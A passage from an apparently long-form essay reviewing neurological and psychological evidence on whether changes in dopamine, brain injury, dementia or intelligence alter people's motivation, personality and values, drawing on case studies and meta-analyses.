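Adam and colleagues gave KD levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and tested whether he would respond more to rewards. In one test, he looked at a cross in the middle of a screen and then moved his eyes as fast as he could to a target on the left or right. Fast eye movements earned money on only one side, which switched from time to time. Healthy people took 206 milliseconds on average to reach the rewarded side and 219 to reach the other. KD took 235 and 236 milliseconds, so the money made no difference to his speed.

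An hour after his first dose, he took 211 milliseconds to look at the paying side and 238 to look at the other. The gap was still there after 12 weeks of treatment, almost disappeared when he stopped taking the drug for four weeks, and came back when he started ropinirole, a dopamine agonist, which stimulates dopamine receptors directly.

His apathy improved moderately on levodopa. On ropinirole, he talked more spontaneously, got on better with other people and took more interest in what was happening around him. He found a job, and his apathy score fell from 8 to 4, which is within the normal range.

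KD wasn't given a placebo for comparison, so some of his improvement may have come from expecting to get better. But expectation probably wouldn't make his eyes move faster toward only one side of a screen. Practice doesn't explain this either, because the effect disappeared when he stopped the drug, even though he had done the test many times by then.

In a second test, players earned more the sooner they moved their eyes after a traffic light turned green, but they paid a small fine if they moved before it did. The best-paid movements came too soon after green to be reactions to it, so players had to plan them while the light was still amber. At first, KD waited for green almost every time. On ropinirole he anticipated it about as often as healthy people do, and his average winnings rose from 14 pence a turn to 27, which matched the best healthy player. Adam and colleagues doubt that KD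 had waited simply because he feared the fine, since he had also ignored the rewards in the other test, which had no fines.

Levodopa did not increase motivation in everyone. Twelve healthy people who took the same dose won no more money in the traffic light test than on a placebo. LD took up to 750 milligrams a day for his loss of drive and did not change. The drug may help only when a patient has too little dopamine activity in the right place and enough healthy tissue left to respond.

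Experiments on larger groups suggest that KD's case was not unique. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* reports that patients with apathy were less willing than other patients to make a physical effort for a reward, particularly a small one. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy in Parkinson's* reports that patients will work harder for the same reward when they have taken their dopamine drugs. Dopamine may make the reward seem larger or the effort seem smaller, and either would make a person more willing to act.

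### When dopamine drugs make people want too much

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, so doctors treat it with levodopa and dopamine agonists. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) found at least one of these behaviours in 13.6% of 3,090 medicated patients interviewed in the United States and Canada.

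| Behaviour | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |
| Two or more of these | 3.9% |

The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest. Among patients taking ropinirole, the drug that got KD back to work, it was 15.5%.

The survey covered each patient only once, so it cannot prove that the drugs caused these behaviours. Younger patients are more prone to them, and if doctors prescribe agonists to younger patients more often, age would explain part of the gap. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson* notes that a manufacturer supported the study, though a company that sells these drugs had little reason to want this result.

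Other evidence makes a drug effect much more likely. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found similar rates of gambling, buying and sexual symptoms, so the disease alone does not seem to cause them. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a French study in which close to half of patients on agonists developed a compulsive behaviour within five years. Doctors report that the behaviour often stops when the patient stops taking the agonist.

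Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6% to 34.8% of people with Parkinson's disease. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found about 45%, but it also counted obsessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication.

The way people learn from rewards may partly explain this. When a reward is better than expected, brain cells release a burst of dopamine, and when an expected reward does not arrive, dopamine briefly dips. A gambler who loses money would normally learn from the dip to avoid the machine. An agonist keeps stimulating the dopamine receptors whether he wins or loses, so it may mask the dip. This fits experiments in which newly diagnosed patients learned well from punishment and badly from reward before treatment, but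 showed the reverse pattern once they took an agonist.

Early on, the disease also destroys more dopamine in the parts of the basal ganglia that control movement than in the parts that respond to reward. A dose that is right for a patient's stiff legs may therefore be too high for his reward system. Both explanations are plausible, but *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* cautions that researchers still do not understand the mechanism well.

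Apathy and compulsion look like opposite ends of one scale, and some patients have moved along it in both directions. When a group of Parkinson's patients with compulsive behaviour had brain surgery and then stopped taking their dopamine agonists, their compulsions eased and their apathy got worse.

But a compulsion is not necessarily a new value. The German guideline defines these disorders by a failure to resist an impulse that harms the patient or someone else. A father who gambles away his daughter's university savings and is horrified by it still cares about her education, and he may love her as much as before. The drug has made him want to gamble more and may have weakened his self-control, but it has not clearly changed what he values. A new value is more likely in someone who takes up painting obsessively and is delighted with it.

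Compulsive behaviour also does not obviously depend on unusually high or low intelligence. Some studies found that patients with these behaviours had weaker working memory or planning, while others found no difference in cognitive function.

### Deep brain stimulation and personality

When drugs no longer control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease well, surgeons can implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the basal ganglia. Because this deep brain stimulation acts close to the circuits for motivation, many doctors and families have wondered whether it changes personality. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2023) list the results for each trait in *Corrigendum*, a correction to their review of this question. Many of the studies found no change in the traits they measured.

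| What researchers measured | Results after stimulation |
|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | No change in three studies |
| Reward dependence, which includes warmth and attachment to others | No change in three studies, a partial decrease in one |
| Conscientiousness | No change in one randomised trial |
| Agreeableness, extraversion and openness | Mixed in the same trial: a decrease or no change |
| Apathy | No change in two reviews of earlier studies, an increase in two other studies |
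| Impulsivity | No change in one study, an increase in another, mixed results in a third |
| Importance of leisure, social and work goals | Some goals became more important and others less, in one study |

The results for reward dependence are the most relevant to love, and they give little reason to think that stimulation usually weakens attachment. However, a study can find no change because it is too small to detect one. Personality questionnaires also measure general habits, so they could miss a change in a particular relationship. For example, a woman who has grown distant from her husband could still describe herself as warm.

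Of the changes in the table, the change in goals is the closest to a change in values, but it has a simpler explanation. In several of the studies Wilt and colleagues reviewed, patients were better able to pursue leisure, social and work activities after the operation. Someone who badly wanted to hold a fishing rod again may rate that goal as less important once he can go fishing every weekend, even though he loves fishing as much as ever.

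The findings on apathy are also hard to interpret, because patients often reduce their dopamine drugs after the operation, when they need less help with movement. If a patient then loses interest in his friends, the cause may be the lower dose and not the electrodes. Adam and colleagues mention patients who became apathetic in this way and recovered on ropinirole.

### Improvement after brain damage

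Researchers have mostly found harm after brain injuries because they have mostly looked for it. King, Manzel and colleagues (2020) looked for improvement in *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*. They studied 97 people, 53 men and 44 women, who had damage in a limited area of the brain after an event such as a stroke or the removal of a benign tumour. Once each patient's condition had stabilised, a relative or friend rated their social behaviour, irritability, lack of emotion, distress, and planning and control.

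Some patients had improved in one or more of these areas. Improvement was most consistently associated with damage to both frontal poles (the foremost tips of the frontal lobes) and to the front of the outer frontal lobe on the right. The patients who improved had been more disturbed before the injury than the others. King and colleagues tentatively suggest that the damage dampened emotions that had been too extreme.

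The same physical change may make one person better and another worse. Suppose emotional intensity runs from 0 to 10 and most families would be happiest with a 5. An injury that takes away 3 points brings a furious husband down from 8 to 5, and his wife is relieved. The same injury takes a calm husband from 5 to 2, and his wife feels that she has lost him. An improvement like the first husband's is therefore not evidence that evaluative circuits have become stronger.

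The link between earlier disturbance and later improvement could also be partly an illusion. Barrash and colleagues used the *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (2017), a form from the same research group, on which relatives rate the patient "before" and "now" in one sitting. If King and colleagues collected their ratings this way, a wife who remembers her husband's old temper as worse than it was will report both a disturbed past and an improvement. Also, people who were already easygoing had little room to improve.

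### Better bets and worse manners

*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports that a man known as MJ got better results than healthy people in one kind of decision. MJ had damaged his vmPFC on both sides when he fell onto railings during an assault, 29 years before he was tested. The researchers compared him with 16 people who had damage to the middle of the frontal lobes on one side only and with 33 healthy people.

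On each turn, the players chose red or blue and then bet between £1 and £20 on their choice. Each colour won either 70% or 30% of the time, and the odds for each changed without warning about every 12 turns. Both colours could have good odds or bad odds at the same time, so a sensible player had to pick the better colour and bet high only when it was likely to win.

Healthy players made two mistakes. They tended to bet about as much as on the previous turn, whatever the current odds, and they bet less when the colour they had not chosen also looked good, although this did not affect their chances of winning. MJ's bets depended less on his previous bet and more on his chance of winning. He picked a winning colour about as often as anyone else, but he won much more when he bet high. He finished with £114, more than any other player, while healthy players won £13.97 on average.

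A worried reader could see MJ as an example of what they fear, a man who became more rational and less caring. He hugs strangers, has trouble taking turns in conversation, and seems to have less empathy than before. He can lose his temper for up to an hour over something minor, and when his partner explains how upsetting it was, he wonders why it mattered so much.

But MJ had not become more intelligent overall. His IQ before the injury, estimated from his reading ability, was probably about 100. Afterward, he scored 95 for verbal comprehension and 117 for reasoning with shapes and patterns, and he had trouble remembering stories and lists of words. He could also take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. If the injury caused both his better bets and his reduced empathy, neither needs to have caused the other.

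Damage to the vmPFC also doesn't reliably make people more rational. The patients with damage on one side were also less biased than healthy players, but they bet more money overall and won only £8.24 on average. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed of value judgements* (Henri-Bhargava et al., 2012) found that 15 patients with damage in this area made less accurate choices between things they liked. In another experiment, whether a choice involved gains or losses swayed people with vmPFC damage more than it swayed others.

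MJ also had nearly three decades to adapt to his injury, and a blow to the head can do widespread harm that a scan does not show. Manohar told Dolan (2021), in *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect on rationality*, that researchers never get to test these patients before the damage. MJ may always have been good at placing bets.

### A boy who came to care again

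One case comes closer to a real reversal in how much someone cares about others. *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy in a boy with a left frontopolar injury* (De Oliveira-Souza, Moll and colleagues, 2024) describes an adolescent who had been gentle, loving and introverted until an accident damaged his left frontal pole. He became severely antisocial, although his cognition was preserved. Nine years later, his antisocial behaviour had begun to fade, and he gradually took more responsibility for his family and cared for them more.

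He was now more outgoing and assertive than he had been as a boy, and he coped well with a life of poverty. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues considered him better adjusted than ever.

They give four likely reasons for his recovery. He was young, the injury did not spread, it spared his vmPFC and nearby areas, and his brain may have divided social understanding between its two halves in an unusual way. Growing up may also have helped, since many teenagers without head injuries get into trouble and then settle down in their twenties.

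The frontal pole was also one of the areas where damage was associated with improvement in King and colleagues' study. The boy first got much worse after damage there, so location alone doesn't determine whether a person improves. Personality before the damage may matter as much. King and colleagues' patients had been more disturbed than most, whereas the boy had been gentle.

### Changes in motivation without changes in intelligence

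Motivation can move in both directions. A drug restored KD's drive, and he lost some of his response to reward when he stopped taking it. If having a value requires drive, these cases suggest that *b* in the earlier equation, the effect of the evaluative circuits, is well above zero for losses and for at least some recoveries.

These cases provide almost no evidence about *a*, the effect of cognitive capacity itself. KD's IQ was already normal when he was apathetic, so he did not need to become more intelligent to want a job. LD's emotions and drive returned while his reasoning stayed poor, and the boy came to care for his family again after an injury that had spared his cognition. To show that higher intelligence strengthens or weakens love, researchers would need to study people whose intelligence rose.

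The idea that a large change in either direction is harmful may be roughly true of dopamine. Too little dopamine can cause apathy, and too much dopamine stimulation can lead to compulsive gambling. But dopamine acts directly on the circuits that make things seem worth having. To extend the pattern to intelligence, we would need evidence that becoming more intelligent also disturbs those circuits.

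A particular method of raising intelligence might also change motivation and emotion. A drug that improved reasoning by stimulating dopamine receptors could make some people gamble, and a trial that measured only IQ would not detect this. Researchers would also have to ask patients' families about money, sex and shopping, and keep asking for years, because changes in behaviour can take a long time to appear.

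## Lost memory and reasoning with values largely kept

Losing cognitive capacity does not seem to be enough to change a person's values, since people with failing memory and reasoning can still care about others when the damage begins far from the evaluative circuits. A column in The Wall Street Journal describes Edith, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who by the end of her life had forgotten even her children's names. She had lost her lively intelligence and her passion for literature and history, but she was as warm and sweet as ever, and her children still saw her as the same person.

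A fond recollection is weak evidence, and Edith did lose her love of books, which she had valued. But researchers have asked families similar questions in larger studies.

### What relatives notice in dementia

Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease are useful to compare because they usually begin in different parts of the brain. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia mainly affects the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, and typically appears before the age of 65. *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Chatzidimitriou, Sioka and colleagues, 2026) lists six signs, of which doctors look for at least three: loss of inhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive behaviour, changes in eating, and poor planning and control. Alzheimer's disease mainly affects areas further back, and memory is usually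 among the first abilities to decline.

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people who had a relative with a neurodegenerative disease. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement. The participants came from online support groups. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

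Family members rated how severe each of the patient's symptoms was, including memory loss and difficulty with language, and how much the patient's character had changed since the disease began. Strohminger and Nichols compared 15 traits that people closely connect with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with 15 that people don't, such as humour, curiosity and intelligence. They also asked four questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

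| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still know who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep the changes go (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Harm to daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed, although Alzheimer's disease and ALS disrupted daily life about as much. Alzheimer's disease clearly made many patients seem different too. Patients with Alzheimer's disease seemed more changed than those with ALS by 1.05 standard deviations, and less changed than those with frontotemporal dementia by 0.45.

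Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to estimate each symptom's effect on how much a patient seemed like a different person, holding the other symptoms constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change predicted an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in this measure. The figure was 0.15 for difficulty with language, and close to zero for memory loss and for the group of traits that included intelligence. In the Association for Psychological Science article *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger said that "someone can change quite a bit and still seem like basically the same person".

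The results for Alzheimer's disease alone are less clear. Moral change was the only significant predictor, and the paper gives its effect as 0.56 in one place and 0.52 in another. Difficulty with planning and abstract thinking had almost no effect (0.07). The estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change. It was not significant (p = 0.097), but an effect of that size would matter, and 114 patients were too few to rule it out.

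The model could also miss indirect harm from memory loss. Suppose a man forgets where he put his wallet and accuses his wife of stealing it. She may rate him as less trustworthy and loyal than he used to be. The change would then count as moral in the model, even though it began with his memory.

Strohminger and Nichols measured how relatives see a patient's identity, not what the patient values. A wife may feel that her husband is the same man because he is still gentle, even if he no longer cares about the causes he used to support. Among patients whose moral traits had changed equally, those with worse memory did not seem much more like strangers to their relatives. This small effect of memory loss does not show that patients with worse memory kept their moral traits.

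Still, the survey contradicts the idea that people become unrecognisable in proportion to how much memory and reasoning they lose. It also helps explain why families find frontotemporal dementia so painful. Patients with more moral change had worse relationships with their relatives (0.59), and nearly all of this association disappeared once the model accounted for how much the patient seemed like a different person.

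### Blood flow and personality

Chatzidimitriou and colleagues looked for the brain areas behind such changes in 25 people in Thessaloniki with early frontotemporal dementia. They measured blood flow, which usually falls where brain cells are less active. A relative or friend of each patient filled in a personality questionnaire twice, once describing the patient about 20 years before the first symptoms and once describing them at the time of the study.

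People who had become much less conscientious tended to have less blood flow in the left premotor cortex, which helps plan actions, and the left posterior cingulate cortex. Greater loss of extraversion was associated with less blood flow in part of the right prefrontal cortex, the right anterior cingulate cortex and part of the left temporal lobe. Scores on a short test of general cognition averaged only 15 out of 30, but they did not correlate significantly with blood flow in any area.

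On the more specific tests, conscientiousness and cognition seem to depend on some of the same tissue. Patients with low blood flow in the same two areas on the left also tended to be slow on a test that involved connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. A patient may therefore become both less dutiful and worse at planning because the same tissue supports both. This fits Barrash and colleagues' finding that poor planning went with lower IQ after brain injury.

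Agreeableness is the trait on the questionnaire closest to warmth, and its decline did not correlate significantly with blood flow in any of the ten brain areas studied. With 25 patients, the study could easily have missed a real connection. Chatzidimitriou and colleagues also looked only at these ten areas, which they chose because blood flow there was very low in most of the patients.

The reported p-values also look too low. In a group of 25, a correlation of 0.44 would ordinarily have a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper gives 0.002. By the usual calculation, only one personality result clearly passes the paper's own threshold: the correlation of 0.64 between loss of extraversion and low blood flow in the right anterior cingulate cortex. The other personality results are reasonable guesses for a larger study to test.

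### Injuries that lower fluid intelligence

Dementia spreads, so it's hard to find a patient who has lost only reasoning ability. A stable injury allows a cleaner test. EVR kept a high IQ while his conduct deteriorated. The ideal patient for this question would be his opposite, someone who reasons much worse than before but whose evaluative circuits are intact.

Researchers know roughly where such an injury would be. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, studied 80 people with damage to a limited part of the cortex. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that don't depend on stored knowledge, such as working out which shape comes next in a series. Patients lost more of it when the damage was in particular regions of the frontal and parietal lobes. The amount of damage in the temporal and occipital lobes made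 no difference.

These frontal and parietal regions lie next to areas that handle language, so damage to those areas might have been the real cause. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in the same 80 patients in their 2018 paper, *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. The multiple-demand system is a network that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. The researchers mapped it by scanning 63 healthy people as they memorised positions on a grid, and mapped the language system by scanning 220 people as they read sentences. They then estimated how much of each patient's damage fell within each system.

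The researchers had no test scores from before the injuries, so they used each patient's age and an IQ estimate based on word knowledge to predict how the patient would have scored on two sets of puzzles. They then compared the predictions with the patients' actual scores. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand system tended to have lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language system was almost unrelated to this loss (0.04). Damage to the language system did predict trouble listing words.

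A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between patients, so the map is a rough guide. Other studies have produced different maps. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), which covered 241 patients, also points to a frontal and parietal network, but it includes the frontal pole and the fibres that connect the regions. Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified* describes a later study in which the critical regions were mainly in the right frontal lobe.

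If the frontal pole does matter for intelligence, the two kinds of damage will be harder to separate. The gentle boy became antisocial after injuring this area, and King and colleagues linked damage there to improvements in personality.

The losses of intelligence can also be fairly small. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, people with frontal damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a test of fluid intelligence, which would be about 7 points on an IQ scale. Even if all these patients loved their family as much as before, we would not know what happens after a loss of 40 points.

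But Woolgar and colleagues tested puzzle-solving, word knowledge and verbal fluency, not love, personality or values. So although there is good evidence that people can lose social feeling and keep their intelligence, these studies can't show that people who lose fluid intelligence keep their values. Barrash and colleagues come closest, because they found no significant link between low test scores and coldness. LD, whose emotions recovered while his reasoning stayed poor, is a single case.

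Researchers could fill the gap by asking relatives of patients like Woolgar's how much each patient cared about particular people and activities before the injury, and how much the patient cares about them now. Woolgar and colleagues calculated that 80 patients give an 85% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A study of that size would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

The researchers would have to be careful about what they count as a lost value, because people can fail to act on their values for reasons other than low fluid intelligence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises earlier studies of people with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Lower fluid intelligence fully explained why these patients did badly at sorting cards by rules that kept changing, but it did not explain why they did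 badly at handling several tasks while keeping an overall goal in mind. A father who keeps missing his son's football matches may still want to be there and reason well, but lose track of the match whenever something else comes up.

### What survives severe amnesia

Memory is also part of cognitive capacity, and some people lose almost all of their ability to form new memories. This happened to the English musician Clive Wearing after a brain infection in 1985. He could remember an experience for only a few seconds. But he still knew that he loved his wife, Deborah, and he greeted her with delight each time she came into the room, even after an absence of only a few minutes. He could also still play the piano.

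Wearing's love for his wife began before his illness, so his case doesn't show whether someone with amnesia can become attached to a new person. An experiment from the same year, by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, suggests that people with amnesia can at least come to like someone new. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, saw photographs of two men and heard that one was good and the other bad. Weeks later they remembered almost nothing of what they had heard, but most preferred the man described as good. A preference between photographs is much less than an attachment, but it shows that feelings about a person can outlast the memory of what caused them.

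Strohminger and Nichols cite some studies of Alzheimer's disease in which losing memories of their own lives weakened patients' sense of self, and others in which patients kept it as long as their personality stayed intact. Patients' own reports are hard to rely on because people with dementia are often unaware of their illness and may not remember what they used to be like.

Severe amnesia can still damage an attachment. A mother who no longer remembers that she has a son can't worry about his safety, and one who doesn't recognise him may treat him as a pleasant visitor. Her warmth toward whoever sits beside her is different from love for him in particular. Edith's children could see that she was still warm, but it's less clear that she was still attached to each of them, since she had forgotten their names.

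### Valuing without being able to plan

Philosophers have discussed people like Edith mainly because families must make decisions for them. Suppose a woman who long valued her independence wrote that she didn't want doctors to prolong her life if she developed dementia. She now has moderate Alzheimer's disease. She no longer cares about independence, but she cares about her family and enjoys their company. Should her doctors follow her old wishes or her present ones?

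The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin favoured her old wishes. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Dworkin distinguished "experiential interests", such as enjoying music and avoiding pain, from "critical interests", the things a person believes make their life better, such as achieving something worthwhile or being a good parent. He thought that critical interests depend on how something fits into a particular life, and that living by one's own convictions has value. He concluded that when a person has lost all sense of their life as a whole, and so can't judge what fits it, their family should be guided by the convictions they held before.

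In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes the premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. In her view, valuing something means thinking that it is good and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. People can usually give some reason for a value, and they often feel proud when they live up to it or ashamed when they don't. None of this requires a view of one's whole life, so a woman with dementia can think it right to help the person in the next chair, and be ashamed when she has been unkind, without being able to describe what her life has been about.

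Jaworska also separates the ability to value from the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she describes a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who holds on to family ties or still believes in helping others, but whose short-term memory is so poor that she is constantly confused and can't work out how to act on either. Jaworska argues that such a patient still has values, and that other people can do the planning for her. If she wants to give her granddaughter a birthday present, someone else can remember the date and drive her to the shop.

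This is a convincing reason not to treat every failure to act as a loss of caring. It is weaker evidence of how many patients keep their values, because it depends on what particular patients do and say. A confused woman may say yes out of politeness when a nurse asks whether family matters to her. It would be stronger evidence if she was visibly happy to see her daughter and tried, however clumsily, to comfort her when the daughter was upset.

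Franklin-Hall thinks Dworkin and Jaworska are each partly right. A person's considered view of what matters most usually deserves more weight than a passing concern, and such views are often about life as a whole. But people can have notions about the good life that they have hardly thought about, while taking their everyday commitments seriously. It would be odd to say that a devoted nurse has no real values because she has no philosophy of life.

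In later work, Jaworska requires even less and argues that caring is enough. By caring she means a strong, lasting and coherent pattern of emotion and attention toward something, which need not include any judgement that it is good. The choice of definition affects how much values depend on cognitive capacity. If valuing requires a view of one's whole life, dementia will destroy values fairly early, almost by definition, but if it requires only lasting emotional concern, a patient can go on valuing her daughter long after she can no longer explain why.

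Under any of these definitions, the woman who prized her independence has lost a value. Jaworska describes the values such patients keep as a reduced version of their original set. The woman already loved her family, and that love now matters more in her life because the competing value is gone.

### Values that need understanding

Some values are much more vulnerable than love of family because holding them requires understanding something complicated. Jaworska's Mr. O'Connor, whom Franklin-Hall also discusses, was a deeply religious man who had found the thought of ending his life completely unacceptable. As Alzheimer's disease weakened his capacity for complex reasoning, most of his religious beliefs gradually faded. But he remained attached to his wife, and he now said he was ready to die because he was grieving for her.

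Grief alone can make a religious person say such a thing, so the gradual fading of his other beliefs is better evidence that his failing reasoning played a part. But Christine Bryden, who has written about her own dementia, reports that her relationship with God grew stronger as her cognitive ability declined. Perhaps her faith relied more on feeling and less on doctrine than his did.

A commitment to a science is probably among the most fragile values. Someone who has devoted her life to number theory has to understand at least roughly what a proof is to care whether anyone proves a particular conjecture. Commitments to distant causes are fragile for a similar reason. A grandmother can see that the child in front of her is hungry, but to care about hungry children on another continent she has to keep in mind people she has never met and have some idea of how her money reaches them. Franklin-Hall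 imagines a Ms. Henderson, who had long given part of her income to her church and meant to do so for life, but who now has dementia and no longer understands that commitment at all.

People can give up an interest and keep the value behind it. Many people value an activity only as long as they can do it well, so a chess player who quits when he can no longer follow the game may have the same standards as before. Others value an activity for how it makes them feel. Wendy Mitchell, who has also written about living with dementia, used to love the bustle of a city and now spends hours looking at the view from her window. If she now finds the city overwhelming, she may still value the same thing, a place where she feels well.

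Understanding an idea may not be enough to keep valuing it, either. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, Mr. Amato used to regard privacy as essential to dignity. He now walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't seem to mind. He may have lost the concept of privacy, which would be a failure of reasoning. Or he may still know what privacy is but no longer care about it, which would suggest a change in his evaluative circuits. His children would see the same behaviour in both cases, but asking him why people close the bathroom door might help them tell which explanation is right.

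When the loss is severe, *a* in the earlier equation is clearly not zero for values that depend on understanding. But each point lost or gained is unlikely to have the same effect. Suppose a mathematician needs 60 points of understanding, on an invented scale, to care about number theory and only 10 to love her daughter. If she falls from 100 points to 40, she stops caring about number theory but still loves her daughter. If she rises from 100 to 160, she still has enough understanding for both. She may take up subjects she couldn't follow before, which would add to her values without replacing any.

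Understanding something better sometimes makes a person care about it less, contrary to what the example assumes. Mr. O'Connor's faith faded because he could no longer follow it, but other people leave a religion after years of careful study. We can learn from dementia which values need a minimum of understanding, but not which ones would survive much greater understanding.

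## Values among people who differ in intelligence

If cognitive capacity shapes values, people who differ in intelligence should also differ in their values. Researchers can test this without studying brain changes, because many thousands of healthy people have taken both an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire.

### Intelligence and personality

Two teams have pooled the results of such studies. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 samples with 162,636 people. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined over 1,300 studies with more than 2 million participants from 50 countries, according to a University of Minnesota summary. The two collections probably overlap, so they are not fully independent.

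The table gives each trait's average correlation with general intelligence and, in brackets, the number of people. Openness covers curiosity and interest in new ideas and art, and agreeableness covers kindness, trust and cooperation.

| Trait | Anglim and colleagues | Stanek and Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 (112,737) | 0.21 (280,446) |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 (109,984) | −0.01 (329,621) |
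| Conscientiousness | −0.02 (120,885) | 0.01 (345,165) |
| Compassion | 0.10 (3,044) or 0.01 (1,477), depending on the questionnaire | 0.21 (357,568) |
| Warmth | −0.05 (30,779) | 0.01 (29,337) |

Random errors in tests and questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. After correcting for this, the two teams estimated the correlation between openness and intelligence at 0.20 and 0.26.

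Fifteen IQ points are one standard deviation, so a correlation of 0.20 means that people with an IQ of 115 are on average 0.20 standard deviations more open than people with an IQ of 100. Someone 0.20 standard deviations above average in openness is more open than 58% of people, compared with 50% for someone of average openness. If we picked one person with each IQ at random, the one with the higher IQ would be more open only about 56% of the time.

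Most of this difference is in how interested people are in ideas. In Anglim and colleagues' data, interest in ideas correlated 0.25 with intelligence, while openness to feelings and to beauty each correlated only 0.06. One explanation they discuss is that people tend to enjoy what they are good at. If people enjoy ideas for their own sake, this is a difference in personal values, as in the earlier example of the mathematician who can care about number theory only if she understands some of it.

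Compassion seems to be an exception to the near-zero results for kindness, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one survey. Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of 0.26 between compassion and intelligence, as high as for openness. In *How Personality Traits Relate to Cognitive Abilities*, a chapter of their book, they conclude that compassion generally goes with higher ability. About 99% of the people in that analysis came from Project Talent, a survey that tested American high-school students in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones report a correlation of −0.01 for the remaining 3,021 people.

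The students who did well on Project Talent's tests may not have been kinder than their classmates. They also seem to have rated themselves as more hardworking, even-tempered, sociable and neat. Including the survey raises the correlation between intelligence and a liking for order from −0.03 to 0.17. High scorers could have produced this pattern by reading the questions more carefully or knowing which answers sounded good, regardless of how they felt about other people.

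### Warmth and attachment

Neither meta-analysis includes a direct measure of how much people love their families. The closest traits are warmth, sentimentality (a tendency to form strong emotional bonds) and dependence (wanting emotional support from others). In Anglim and colleagues' data, these traits had correlations with intelligence of −0.05, −0.04 and −0.05, respectively. A correlation of −0.05 means that people with 15 more IQ points rank, on average, about two places lower in warmth out of 100 people.

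Even these small differences may arise partly because the samples include both men and women. Sentimentality and dependence belong to the broader trait of emotionality, which correlated −0.07 with intelligence. In these samples, women scored 0.88 standard deviations higher than men on emotionality, and men scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence tests. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, those two gaps would produce a correlation of about −0.04 even if emotionality and intelligence were unrelated within each sex.

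Studies can also differ from one another when their average is near zero. In 16 samples that took the WAIS, a thorough IQ test that an examiner gives in person, more intelligent people were slightly more agreeable (0.12). These results don't suggest that intelligent people are generally cold, though small differences in either direction are possible.

Comparisons between people also bear on the idea that any change in intelligence, whether a loss or a gain, affects values in the same way. If unusual intelligence were itself disruptive, people with very high and very low IQs might both be colder than people in the middle. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relationships between intelligence and personality and found minimal evidence of them.

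*Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis in which gifted people also scored higher on openness than others, by 0.47 standard deviations. If their average IQ was about 135, a linear estimate from Anglim and colleagues' uncorrected figure would give a similar difference of 0.40. But this is weak evidence against any-change symmetry, because someone who has always had an IQ of 135 has not departed from their brain's usual state.

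### Asking people what matters to them

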